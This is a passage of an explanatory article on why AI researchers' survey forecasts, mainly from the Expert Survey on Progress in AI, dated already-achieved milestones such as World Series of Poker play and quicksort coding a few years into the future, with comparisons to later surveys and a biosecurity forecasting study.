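# Why expert forecasts of AI milestone dates keep placing already-achieved milestones a few years ahead

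## How surveys ask experts to date AI milestones

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often ask when AI will first be able to do a particular task, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room or writing a bestselling novel. These tasks are called milestones. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Their combined forecast was an even chance that AI would reach that level by 2027. Judges who have compared the task with the record of AI systems say that AI had reached it in 2019.

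The researchers expected AI to reach the poker milestone in five years, though it had done so three years earlier, and poker was not the only such case on the 2022 list. These mistakes are useful because nobody can yet grade most forecasts about AI. The same survey dated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, to about 2060, and readers have to decide how far to trust that date. A question about a task that AI has already done can be graded immediately. If the errors on such questions come from vague wording in the questionnaire, the long-range forecasts need a different correction than if they come from a habit of underrating progress.

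### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The poker forecast comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led through four rounds. For the first two, the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. From 2023 they also wrote to authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

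| Round | When researchers answered | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | two | 352 | somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | two | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | six | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | six | 1,580 | 10% |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' overview of the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its pages on single rounds. Recruitment differed between rounds. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers of that round split the conference authors at random between their own survey and another group's, and contacted about 4,271 people. A year later they found more than 20,000 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and paid respondents $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. For the latest round, Portfolio's *Nem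 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. They did not publish those results until September 2026.

The respondents are AI researchers, and few of them do forecasting. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive.

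The sample also underrepresents industry researchers. Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Portfolio reports that the organisers thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, since those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws. This matters for dating milestones because the survey is most likely to miss the people most likely to know what the newest systems can do.

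The surveys asked each respondent to date four milestone tasks, chosen at random from a list of 32 in 2022 and 39 in 2023. In 2023, each task received around 250 estimates. In 2022, the 738 respondents could have given at most about 92 estimates per task, and probably gave fewer, because only 73% finished the questionnaire. The 2022 date for any single task therefore rests on a few dozen people, and mostly different people dated each task. A small difference between two tasks means little because it could reflect who was assigned which task, though this is less likely to explain a pattern across many tasks.

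The 2022 survey assigned questions at random, except to people who had taken part in 2016 or in a similar survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. They got their old questions again so that AI Impacts could compare the same researchers' answers over time. Zhang and colleagues had changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own.

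### What "feasible" means

ESPAI asks when building an AI poker player will be feasible, not when somebody will build one. It defines a task as feasible if at least one of the labs with the most money and staff could, in under a year, get AI to do it if the lab chose to. It tells respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

This definition should make the dates earlier. Before the public sees a machine do a task, a lab has to decide the task is worth doing, do the work, and announce the result. The definition doesn't require the decision or the announcement, and it allows up to a year for the work. If a lab with ample resources needs ten months to build a system and shows it in July, the task was already feasible the previous September. A task no lab cares about may be feasible for many years before anyone demonstrates it, if anyone ever does. Assembling any LEGO set from its instructions,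 another task on the list, could easily be one of these.

This makes the poker forecast look worse. Taken literally, it means the 2022 respondents saw an even chance that in 2027 the world's richest labs would still be unable to produce a winning player with a year's work. A forecast of when such a player would be demonstrated should have been even later.

The definition also makes it much easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. A public demonstration proves that a task was feasible by that date, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it was infeasible, since perhaps nobody tried. Anyone counting errors in these surveys will therefore tend to find the late ones.

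All this assumes that respondents keep the definition in mind while they answer, and some may not. A separate set of questions, about the automation of whole occupations, carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) thought it possible, based on their trials of the questionnaire, that some people had adoption in mind anyway. They do not report the same for the narrower tasks, though it would not be surprising there.

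### Two ways of asking for a date

Every timing question in ESPAI comes in two forms. The software assigns each respondent to one of them by an even random split and keeps to it throughout, to limit confusion. For the poker task the two questions run, in substance:

- **Fixed-probabilities framing:** In how many years will AI be able to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, with a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%)?
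- **Fixed-years framing:** How likely is it that AI will be able to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker within the next 10 years, the next 20 years and the next 50 years?

Suppose that one respondent in 2022 gets the fixed-probabilities form and writes 2, 5 and 15 years. She has directly stated that her 50% date, the year by which she gives the milestone an even chance of being feasible, is 2027. A colleague gets the fixed-years form and writes 70%, 90% and 99%. If his answers make sense, his 50% date falls within the first ten years, but an analyst has to work out the year.

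Either way, the organisers end up with three pairs, each joining a year to a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides the analysis into two steps, fitting a continuous probability curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. ESPAI combines them by taking a plain average. The resulting curve, called the aggregate forecast, gives the group's probability that the milestone will be feasible by each future year. The group's 50% date is the year in which that curve reaches one half. The 2027 date that "researchers" gave for the poker milestone is a 50% date of this kind. It could be 2027 even if hardly any of them wrote down that year, and some may have thought the milestone had already been achieved.

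The fixed-years framing has produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities framing in every round for which Grace and colleagues report the comparison. In 2023, answers to the fixed-years questions implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years under fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

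The forecast distance is the number of years between the survey and the 50% date. For poker in 2022 it was five years. The date and the distance can change by different amounts from one survey to the next. The 2016 respondents dated HLMI to 2061, 45 years away. When AI Impacts first reported the 2022 results, the date was 2059, 37 years away. (Later changes to the code and data cleaning made it 2060.) The date had moved only two years earlier, but the distance had shrunk by eight because six years had passed between the surveys.

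### Why the list included tasks that AI had already done

For the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues deliberately kept all the tasks from the 2016 survey, whether or not they would have judged them already achieved. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that asking nearly identical questions in each round lets the organisers report how opinion has changed. If they had removed every task they thought was finished, they would also have had to decide each doubtful case, and the later lists would have contained only the tasks that had proved hard.

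In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say that all 32 tasks on the 2022 list came from the 2016 survey, with small edits to keep the descriptions accurate. The journal version compares only 18 tasks with their 2016 dates. The researchers added seven tasks in 2023, including building a website that can take payments and fine-tuning a language model without human help.

Even after the edits, several task descriptions contain notes on the state of the art based on research from 2015 and 2016. In 2023, respondents who were given the task of recognising a new kind of object from a single labelled picture read that "Currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples" for classification. The LEGO task comes with a 2016 result about joining single large pieces. A respondent who takes such a note as current has some reason to think AI cannot yet do the task. The poker task has no note, so outdated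 notes cannot explain the forecasts for it.

ESPAI's test of whether researchers know what AI can already do is a by-product of keeping old questions. Respondents to the timing questions give only years and probabilities, so an answer of "five years" for poker does not show whether the respondent has never heard of the systems that play it, knows of them but thinks they fall short of the description, or guessed a round number.

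### Three errors that look alike

At least three kinds of error can make a forecast turn out too late. They are often grouped together, but an explanation for one may not apply to the others.

A milestone counts as reached if judges say AI had met it before the survey. Poker was a reached milestone that experts dated in the future. This is a mistake about the present, so bad luck can't excuse it. A forecaster who gives an event even odds of happening by 2027 may have been reasonable even if it happens in 2024, since such events happen by the given date about half the time. If the event has already happened, the right answer is 100% probability at zero years, and any probability on later dates is an error. This holds only if the judges are right that AI had done what the description requires, which is a separate dispute.

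An imminent milestone is one that AI had not met when the survey was taken but met within months. Under the survey's definition of feasible, dating such a milestone years ahead is strictly an error about the present, not just a forecasting error. If a leading lab shows a system in November, it could evidently build that system within a year of July, so the task was already feasible in July. The error seems milder than misdating a reached milestone, for which the evidence was normally public. No public demonstration of an imminent milestone existed yet, and the evidence may have been available only inside a single company.

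Only repeated surveys can show whether forecast dates recede. If researchers say 2027 in 2022 and 2028 in 2023, the date has moved a year later but is still five years away. This may be a sensible revision if AI has not done the task and expected progress did not come. The date need not recede when AI has already done the task, since respondents can say 2027 in both rounds and be wrong about the present each time. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with their 2016 forecasts, 15 had later dates and 3 had earlier ones. Except for returning respondents, though, each round draws a fresh sample. A receding date therefore mostly shows that one group of researchers gave a later answer than an earlier group did, and only the returning respondents can show whether individuals put off their own predictions.

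## What the 2022 survey showed about tasks AI could already do

The 2022 errors need explaining because AI researchers who answered the same questions in 2016 did fairly well at dating milestones. Both groups came from the same two conferences, and their response rates were similar (21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022).

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the dates from the 2016 survey with what AI had done by June 2023. He counted six milestones that respondents had dated too early and six that they had dated too late, and saw no bias in either direction. His table shows seven or eight in the "too early" group, depending on whether half a year counts as a miss, but the difference is too small to matter much. The 2016 respondents had put winning poker in 2019 and a well-graded school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged both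 exactly right. They were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and this was the only prediction they held that confidently that failed to come true in time.

Three months earlier Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had given the same forecasts a numerical grade. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened:

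$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for milestone $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if AI met the milestone and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of milestones. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks at random among 10%, 50% and 90%, the three probabilities in ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions, scores 0.36 on average.

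To apply this, Levermore needed the probability respondents had given that each task would be feasible by a particular date. A task counts as "feasible" if a lab could do it within a year, so he treated tasks publicly demonstrated by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022, about five and a half years after the survey. He then took the median answers and rounded down, so a task given 10% at three years and 50% at ten years was scored as a 10% forecast.

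The respondents scored 0.21, where lower scores are better. Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and the forecasts implied about 9. He also rescored the forecasts after lengthening or shortening all the expected waits by the same factor. Lengthening them raised the score to 0.25 with a factor of 1.2 and 0.26 with a factor of 1.5. Shortening them by the same factors raised it to 0.24 and 0.29. If the 2016 respondents had generally underrated progress, making their dates earlier should have improved the score.

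A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen could have matched it by giving each a 31% chance. To test whether respondents knew which tasks AI would achieve first, Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the milestones. The score worsened to 0.31, but he did this only once, and by his method the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The 2016 answers therefore reflected some knowledge of particular tasks, but probably not much.

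Levermore scored 24 of the 32 forecasts at 10%, and six of those milestones happened, when two or three would be expected. Rounding explains some of that gap, since many of those tasks really had a chance between 10% and 50%. Of the seven he scored at 50%, three happened.

### The dates that respondents gave in 2022

Alexander graded the 2022 dates and found that nine milestones had come earlier than their 50% dates and none had come on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside what he calls the respondents' 90% confidence interval, meaning that respondents had given each of those eight less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

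The count of nine milestones early and none late overstates how badly the forecasts did, because the earliest 50% date on the 2022 list was 2024 and no milestone could have been late by June 2023. Nine of the dates from the 2016 survey had passed by the end of 2022, so those forecasts could miss in both directions. The eight milestones that were met despite being given less than a 10% chance are stronger evidence of error. Even if all 32 milestones had been given a chance just under 10%, only about three would be expected to be met. However, a single system, ChatGPT, accounted for five of the nine early milestones, so the nine were not independent.

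Three of the nine need no such allowances, because AI had met them before the survey opened:

| Milestone | Year AI met it | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 2021 | 2025 |

The poker system was Pluribus, which beat human professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em in 2019. The second task is to sort pictures into categories that were absent from the system's training data, after training on similar pictures from other categories. Quicksort is a standard method of sorting a list, and Levermore credits Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, with that milestone. There is a separate dispute over whether the poker and quicksort results match the survey's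 descriptions, although all three of Alexander's judges agreed about poker.

Respondents may also have misdated a fourth task, which was to watch a short video of a scene and build a 3D model good enough to make a realistic video from a different angle. Alexander's table for the 2016 forecasts lists AI as having done this in 2021, but his table for the 2022 forecasts lists it as still undone, with a 50% date of 2027. The tables can't both be right, and if the first one is, AI could already do this task before the 2022 survey.

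*Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, reports that the 2022 respondents expected AI to write simple Python code such as quicksort "around 2027", two years later than in Alexander's table. The dates probably differ because the two sources combine the same answers differently. 80,000 Hours reproduces a chart by Grace and colleagues of the aggregate forecast, which is the average of all respondents' curves, while Alexander seems to have used medians. For the 2016 survey, 31 of his 32 dates match the median answers that Levermore lists for the fixed-probabilities questions, counted in years from 2016 (StarCraft is a year off). His 2022 dates appear to be the same kind of median.

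The averaged curve would tend to give a later date because it includes the fixed-years answers, which usually run later, and gives more weight to people with very distant dates. Suppose three respondents have 50% dates 2, 3 and 20 years away. The median is three years, but their probabilities at the three-year mark might be 70%, 50% and 2%. These average to 41%, so the averaged curve would reach 50% later. If this is right, the 2027 date for poker is probably a median too, since it comes from the same table, and the averaged curve for poker could cross 50% in a different year. Both dates for quicksort are years too late, since AI had met that milestone in 2021.

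### The five milestones that ChatGPT met

The errors in the table may come from how respondents read the questions rather than from ignorance of what AI could do. A researcher who knows that AI plays excellent poker may see poker on a list of things AI might one day do and conclude that the question is about something harder. Zero years was an acceptable answer, and Alexander reports that a few respondents gave it, but others may have thought it too odd to be what the organisers wanted.

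Alexander tested this with milestones that AI had not yet met when the survey closed on 3 August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, almost four months later (Alexander rounds this to three). His judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones. The 2022 respondents had put them these distances away:

- sorting lists of numbers much longer than any in the training data: 5 years
- answering easily searched factual questions better than an expert with internet access: 4 years
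- doing the same for open-ended factual questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave starts: 5 years
- giving good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer: 10 years
- explaining a machine's moves in a computer game to a layman: 9 years

AI had not yet done these tasks, so respondents had no reason to suspect trick questions about past achievements. They still placed these tasks further off, on average, than the three finished ones, which they put three to five years away. Confusion at seeing old achievements on the list therefore can't be the main reason for the late dates, though it may have made the poker date somewhat later.

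The comparison also shows that missing the news doesn't fully explain the late dates. A respondent who dated poker to 2027 may never have heard of Pluribus, but ChatGPT had not been released in July 2022. There were still public signs of progress in language models. In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a language model much like its predecessors but trained with more computing power, and it improved about as much as earlier work on scaling had predicted. Around then, two months before the survey opened, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their date for a form of general AI much earlier. According to Alexander, the later release of ChatGPT hardly changed that forecast. The Metaculus question was much broader than any of the five tasks, so this shows only that people who followed the field closely could see language models advancing quickly.

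Several other explanations also fit these results. Respondents who habitually say "five years" for anything that sounds fairly hard would have missed these five milestones in the same way as the finished ones. So would respondents who underrated language models, or who took "better than an expert" more literally than the judges did. The five are also a weaker comparison than Alexander's term "control group" suggests, because nobody assigned tasks to the two groups at random, and the ChatGPT tasks mostly involve answering questions in words, while the finished ones involve a card game, pictures and code. And because one product met all five, they are closer to one missed event than to five.

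### Angry Birds and the order of achievements

The 2022 respondents misjudged the dates, and they mostly didn't know which tasks would come first either. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones that AI went on to do. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With just 32 milestones, a correlation this low is hard to distinguish from zero, but it is also compatible with a true value approaching 0.5. The result is therefore evidence that the respondents predicted the order poorly, but it doesn't prove that they had no idea.

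Angry Birds had the earliest 50% date of any task in the 2022 survey, at 2024. Players fire a limited supply of birds from a slingshot at structures that shelter green pigs, and must destroy all the pigs. The survey's task is to play new levels better than the best human players, which is also the long-term goal of an annual competition for Angry Birds programs. Humans were still undefeated at the 2017 competition in Melbourne, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. A December 2022 blog post, *Angry AI Birds*, quotes the organisers as writing that none of the best agents "comes close to good human players". No program based on deep learning had reached the semi-finals. Most entrants' programs looked for a good shot with the current bird and did not plan ahead.

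Alexander still counted the task as undone in June 2023, but the survey asked what a leading lab could do if it tried, so the respondents may have been right. Levermore thinks AI had not beaten the best players mainly because no lab had seriously tried. The game looks well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, because each shot is simple to describe and the result is easy to score. The competition's entrants did try and kept losing, which is some evidence that the respondents were wrong, but those entrants lacked a leading lab's money and staff.

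Levermore also roughly guessed that if the top labs had started working on four neglected tasks in early 2022, there was a 40–50% chance they would have managed two of them within the year. The tasks were Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and mastering Go from no more games than a human professional plays. He spent less than 15 minutes on the estimate and put little weight on it.

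It is unclear whether AI has met the Angry Birds milestone by December 2026. In August 2025, *DeepPHY*, a benchmark of physical reasoning for models that take in both images and text, still used the game as a test. The model is given a screenshot of a level and chooses an angle and power for each shot. This is weak evidence that the milestone is unmet, because researchers often test general-purpose models on games that some specialised program already plays very well.

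### How much depends on the judges

These results rest on a small number of milestones and on very few people's judgments about which ones AI had met. Alexander used three judges. Levermore made his own judgments, gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met, and warned that he had written his post quickly. The two also did not work independently. Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's post, and after it appeared they argued over individual milestones in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post is titled *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*.

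Alexander questioned five of Levermore's 32 verdicts, and Levermore changed two. He had counted the computer game StarCraft as won, but withdrew that milestone after Alexander pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. (Another commenter thought it could go either way, since DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act.) Levermore had also denied that AI could explain its moves in games. He changed his mind after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him and then described an imaginary game of *Montezuma's Revenge* played by another AI. This is weak evidence for one of the five ChatGPT milestones, because the task requires explaining moves that a machine actually made, and no machine had played the *Montezuma's Revenge* game that ChatGPT described.

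The two changes raised the 2016 respondents' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Levermore at first thought AI history essays were too weak to count, citing a teacher who had given two of ChatGPT's 9 out of 20 or lower. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was good enough, but left the score alone because Bing had come out after his cut-off. Counting the essay would have raised the score to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for dates either 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner. His main conclusion, that the 2016 dates were not skewed early or late, still holds with the essay counted.

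Alexander wanted to mark speech transcription as unmet because AI fell short of the best human transcribers. Levermore replied that the task description requires only the level of a typical human, and he thought Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, was good enough. A third commenter then ran Whisper on a noisy recording with varied accents and found it worse than a typical person. Alexander's essay lists the task as met in 2022 in one table and as unmet in the other. To assess AI translation, Alexander tried a few passages in ChatGPT and Levermore asked three bilingual friends.

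Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, who helped analyse the 2022 data, argues that large language models shouldn't count for either of the two sorting milestones, because the descriptions require the system to work out the method in a particular way. If he is right, quicksort drops off the list of reached milestones, leaving only poker and image grouping. ChatGPT would also no longer count as having achieved the task of sorting long lists, though Levermore had counted that task because of a different program, which Stein-Perlman was willing to accept. The 2022 total therefore ranges from two reached milestones on a strict count to four on the most generous one.

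Alexander and Levermore also discussed the contrast between the two surveys in the comments under the post. Alexander had just looked at the 2022 data and suspected that the earlier group "only did okay last time by luck/coincidence". He didn't think the experts could be defended by saying that AI was predictable up to the summer of 2022 and unpredictable after it, because the 2016 group's correct forecasts included ChatGPT's achievements. Levermore saw some improvement in the 2022 answers, such as a shorter predicted wait for a Top 40 song, but agreed that many looked bad and thought the respondents were poorly informed about recent work. In his later essay, Alexander suggested more specifically that respondents in both surveys gave moderately hard-sounding tasks about five to ten years, which happened to be roughly how long many of the tasks in the 2016 survey took.

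## Whether the pattern appeared again in later surveys

The 2022 results might have been a fluke, because few people dated each task and much depended on one product. The October 2023 round is a better test, since far more people dated each task and ChatGPT had been public for ten months. By then, according to Alexander's judges, AI had met all nine of the milestones he counted as early, so any forecast that placed one of them in the future was already wrong.

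### The 2023 dates for finished tasks

Researchers as a whole had revised in the right direction. Grace and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved to an earlier 50% date and 11 moved to a later one. The average date came 1.0 year earlier. More than a year had passed between the surveys, so the average wait shrank by about two years. (They give the average shift a standard error of 0.18 years, but a standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks implies about 0.35. The shift is hard to put down to chance with either figure.)

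The results for the nine finished tasks are more mixed. Grace and colleagues print exact dates only for the most distant tasks and plot the rest on two charts, one ordered by date and the other by change since 2022. The second and third columns below come from the order of the tasks on those charts. The last column, with confidence intervals in brackets, comes from a statistical comparison that uses only the answers to the fixed-probabilities questions.

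| Milestone | Place among 39 tasks, soonest first | 50% date compared with 2022 | Years by which the wait shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code such as quicksort | 1st | earlier | 2.5 (−0.7 to 5.7) |
| High-school history essay | 2nd | later | 1.2 (−0.2 to 2.7) |
| Easily searched factual questions | 4th | earlier | 1.6 (−1.1 to 4.3) |
| World Series of Poker | 5th | later | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.5) |
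| Open-ended factual questions | 8th | earlier | 2.3 (0.2 to 4.3) |
| Grouping unfamiliar images | 10th | later | 0.2 (−1.8 to 2.3) |
| Questions with no settled answer | 12th | earlier | 5.0 (1.1 to 8.9) |
| Sorting very long lists | 23rd | later | 0.9 (−2.1 to 3.8) |
| Explaining a machine's game moves | 28th | earlier | 1.8 (−1.3 to 4.8) |

The last column appears to show changes in the wait rather than in the calendar date, because only five of the 32 tasks show an increase, while 11 dates moved later. If respondents in 2023 had repeated the dates from 2022, the waits would have shrunk by a little over a year.

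In the charts, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model without human help by 2028, and that task was 18th in order of predicted date. Seven of the nine finished tasks came before it, so their 50% dates were 2028 or earlier. The other two, sorting long lists and explaining game moves, came after it but still within ten years of the survey.

In 2022, researchers predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in five years. In the 2023 survey, a little more than a year later, the predicted wait was about one year shorter, so the predicted date hardly moved, and it moved later when answers from both framings were combined. Pluribus had beaten professional players four years before the 2023 survey. The predicted wait for image grouping barely changed, so the predicted date moved about a year later. The intervals are too wide for either change to mean much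 by itself (the poker wait could have shrunk by three years or grown by one). The 2023 survey shows that the error on these two tasks persisted, but it can't show that the error grew.

The Python forecast improved more. 80,000 Hours read the averaged 2022 forecast as reaching 50% around 2027. If the time between the survey and the forecast date shrank by the same two and a half years, the new date would be about the end of 2025, two years after the new survey. This estimate is rough because it applies a change measured in one framing to a date that combines both. If it is close, researchers gave only a 50% chance that by the end of 2025 a leading lab could produce a system to write a sorting program, although ChatGPT users had already been asking for such programs for most of a year at the time of the survey.

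Grace and colleagues fit each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that starts from zero probability on the day of the survey. The combined 50% date must therefore fall at least slightly after the survey, even for a task that everybody knows to be finished, so a future date does not prove a mistake. But if most respondents had answered "zero years", the combined date would have fallen within weeks or months of October 2023. A wait of around four years for poker is far too long for the curve to explain.

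The largest improvement was on factual questions with no settled answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct. Respondents in 2022 had put that task ten years away, and the predicted wait then fell by about five years. In the meantime, any researcher could have tried such a question on ChatGPT, but nothing comparable had happened in poker. Respondents seem to have updated on what they had seen for themselves. The history essay is an exception, because ChatGPT writes those too, yet the predicted date moved later. But it was already the second-soonest task on the list, so its predicted wait had less room to fall.

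The 2023 respondents also seem to have had a better idea than the 2022 group of which tasks were easy for AI. Seven of the nine finished tasks were among the 12 they expected soonest, whereas a random ordering would have put about three there. The 2023 group had some advantage, since they had seen ChatGPT do several of the tasks. Even so, they gave the finished tasks dates in the future.

The wider choice of venues in 2023 is unlikely to explain any of this, because the 58% of respondents who had published at one of the original two conferences had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

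### The 2024 survey

Portfolio's account of the December 2024 round reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round, and of all occupations being automated by 2098. It gives no dates for individual tasks, so it can't show whether researchers still predict future dates for the poker or quicksort milestones.

The earlier HLMI date cannot replace a task table, because a group can become much more optimistic about AI in general without correcting its view of a finished task. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer while the poker date moved later. The most useful dates to check from the 2024 round are those for poker and quicksort. AI had met those milestones about five and three years earlier, and researchers had had another 14 months of widely used chatbots in which to see AI write code. If the quicksort date had dropped almost to the date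 of the survey while poker stayed years away, that would suggest that researchers correct an error when they see the evidence in their own work. If both had stayed years away, the problem would more likely be in how people answer such questions.

### A virology test that experts dated to 2030

All the respondents so far were AI researchers, and somebody had to judge whether a system matched a written description. A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, differs on both points. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how growing abilities in large language models would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

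According to a memo by the Forecasting Research Institute, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists were "superforecasters", whom the institute invited because they had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Neither group consisted of specialists in language models.

One milestone was for a model to match a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, which its makers developed with 57 virologists. Whether a model has matched the team's score is much less open to dispute than whether it is, say, "better than an expert".

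The respondents had good reason to take the date seriously. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models had reached certain capabilities, including this one. If models reached those capabilities years ahead of the forecast, then by the experts' estimates the fivefold increase in risk would also come years earlier than they expected.

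The experts and superforecasters thought that models would take until 2030 to gain particular capabilities of this kind, but models gained some of them within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Matching a top team on the virology test was probably among them. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of individual virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. Matching a top team is harder than beating individuals, so that figure doesn't prove that models had done it, but it leaves a small gap for them to close by 2030.

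This milestone was imminent, like the five that ChatGPT met, so the mistake was less embarrassing than predicting 2027 for poker. The respondents were also predicting when models would reach a score, whereas ESPAI used the looser test of whether a milestone was feasible.

The case is still useful because it weakens two possible explanations for the error. The first is that machine learning researchers may have habits of their own, such as holding AI to an unusually high standard, but biologists made the same sort of error. The second is a lack of forecasting skill. Few of ESPAI's respondents do forecasting, but the superforecasters do it very well, and they also expected to wait until 2030. The two groups may still have shared a lack of knowledge about AI.

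One striking miss doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were overall. The institute asked about 13 capabilities, and the announcement draws attention to the ones that models reached early. As with the 2022 dates, it is also too soon to tell whether any capabilities will arrive later than forecast.

Forecasters in the same field have also overestimated AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to see whether access to language models helped novices with laboratory tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The models helped less than the forecasters expected. The forecasters also overestimated the novices who had only the internet. Their median forecast was that 12% of this group would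 succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did.

The trial involved no forecasts of milestone dates, so it isn't strictly a counterexample, but it is evidence against the idea that experts underrate AI in every respect. An expert could underestimate how well models do on a written test and overestimate how much they help in practice, particularly if the expert assumes that the two go together. Most ESPAI milestones, such as answering questions or winning a game, are more like the test than the trial.

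### A survey in which many researchers answered "already"

AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 were much more willing than the 2022 respondents to say a milestone had already been reached. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the 103 researchers said artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

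Nobody can say which answers are right, because people who agree on what current systems can do still disagree about whether they amount to AGI. The poll was also small, and Playtech does not say how Cybernews chose the researchers. But the answers show how the median can be a future date even when a sizeable minority think the event has happened. "Already" and "within two years" add up to 46.6%, so if the remaining respondents all chose later dates, the median answer would be three to five years. A headline could then report that as the researchers' forecast, although more than a fifth of them think AGI is here.

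The result was similar for self-improving AI, meaning a system that helps build a better version of itself and can repeat the process with little human help. About a quarter of respondents (26.2%) said it already exists, and 35% put it between three and 25 years away. If the poker answers in ESPAI were split this way, the 2027 date would reflect disagreement about whether AI had already done the task more than a shared belief that it was five years away. We can't tell which is true from the combined dates alone.

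### The cases side by side

The table collects the cases from all these surveys. The last column rates how certain it is that AI had met the milestone, which depends on how ambiguous the wording is and whether judges agreed. Tasks repeated across surveys are not independent evidence. For example, if the verdict on quicksort is wrong, it must be removed from both ESPAI rounds.

| Survey | Milestone | Date met | 50% date | Strength of the resolution |
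|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Fairly strong: all three of Alexander's judges agreed |
| ESPAI 2022 | Grouping unfamiliar images | 2021 | 2025 | Moderate: rests on a few people's judgment |
| ESPAI 2022 | Simple Python code | 2021 | 2025 | Disputed: the description may require a particular method |
| ESPAI 2022 | Five tasks that ChatGPT met | November 2022 | 2026 to 2032 | Mixed: one product met all five, and some wording is demanding |
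| ESPAI 2023 | World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2028 or earlier, probably about 2027 | Fairly strong, as in 2022 |
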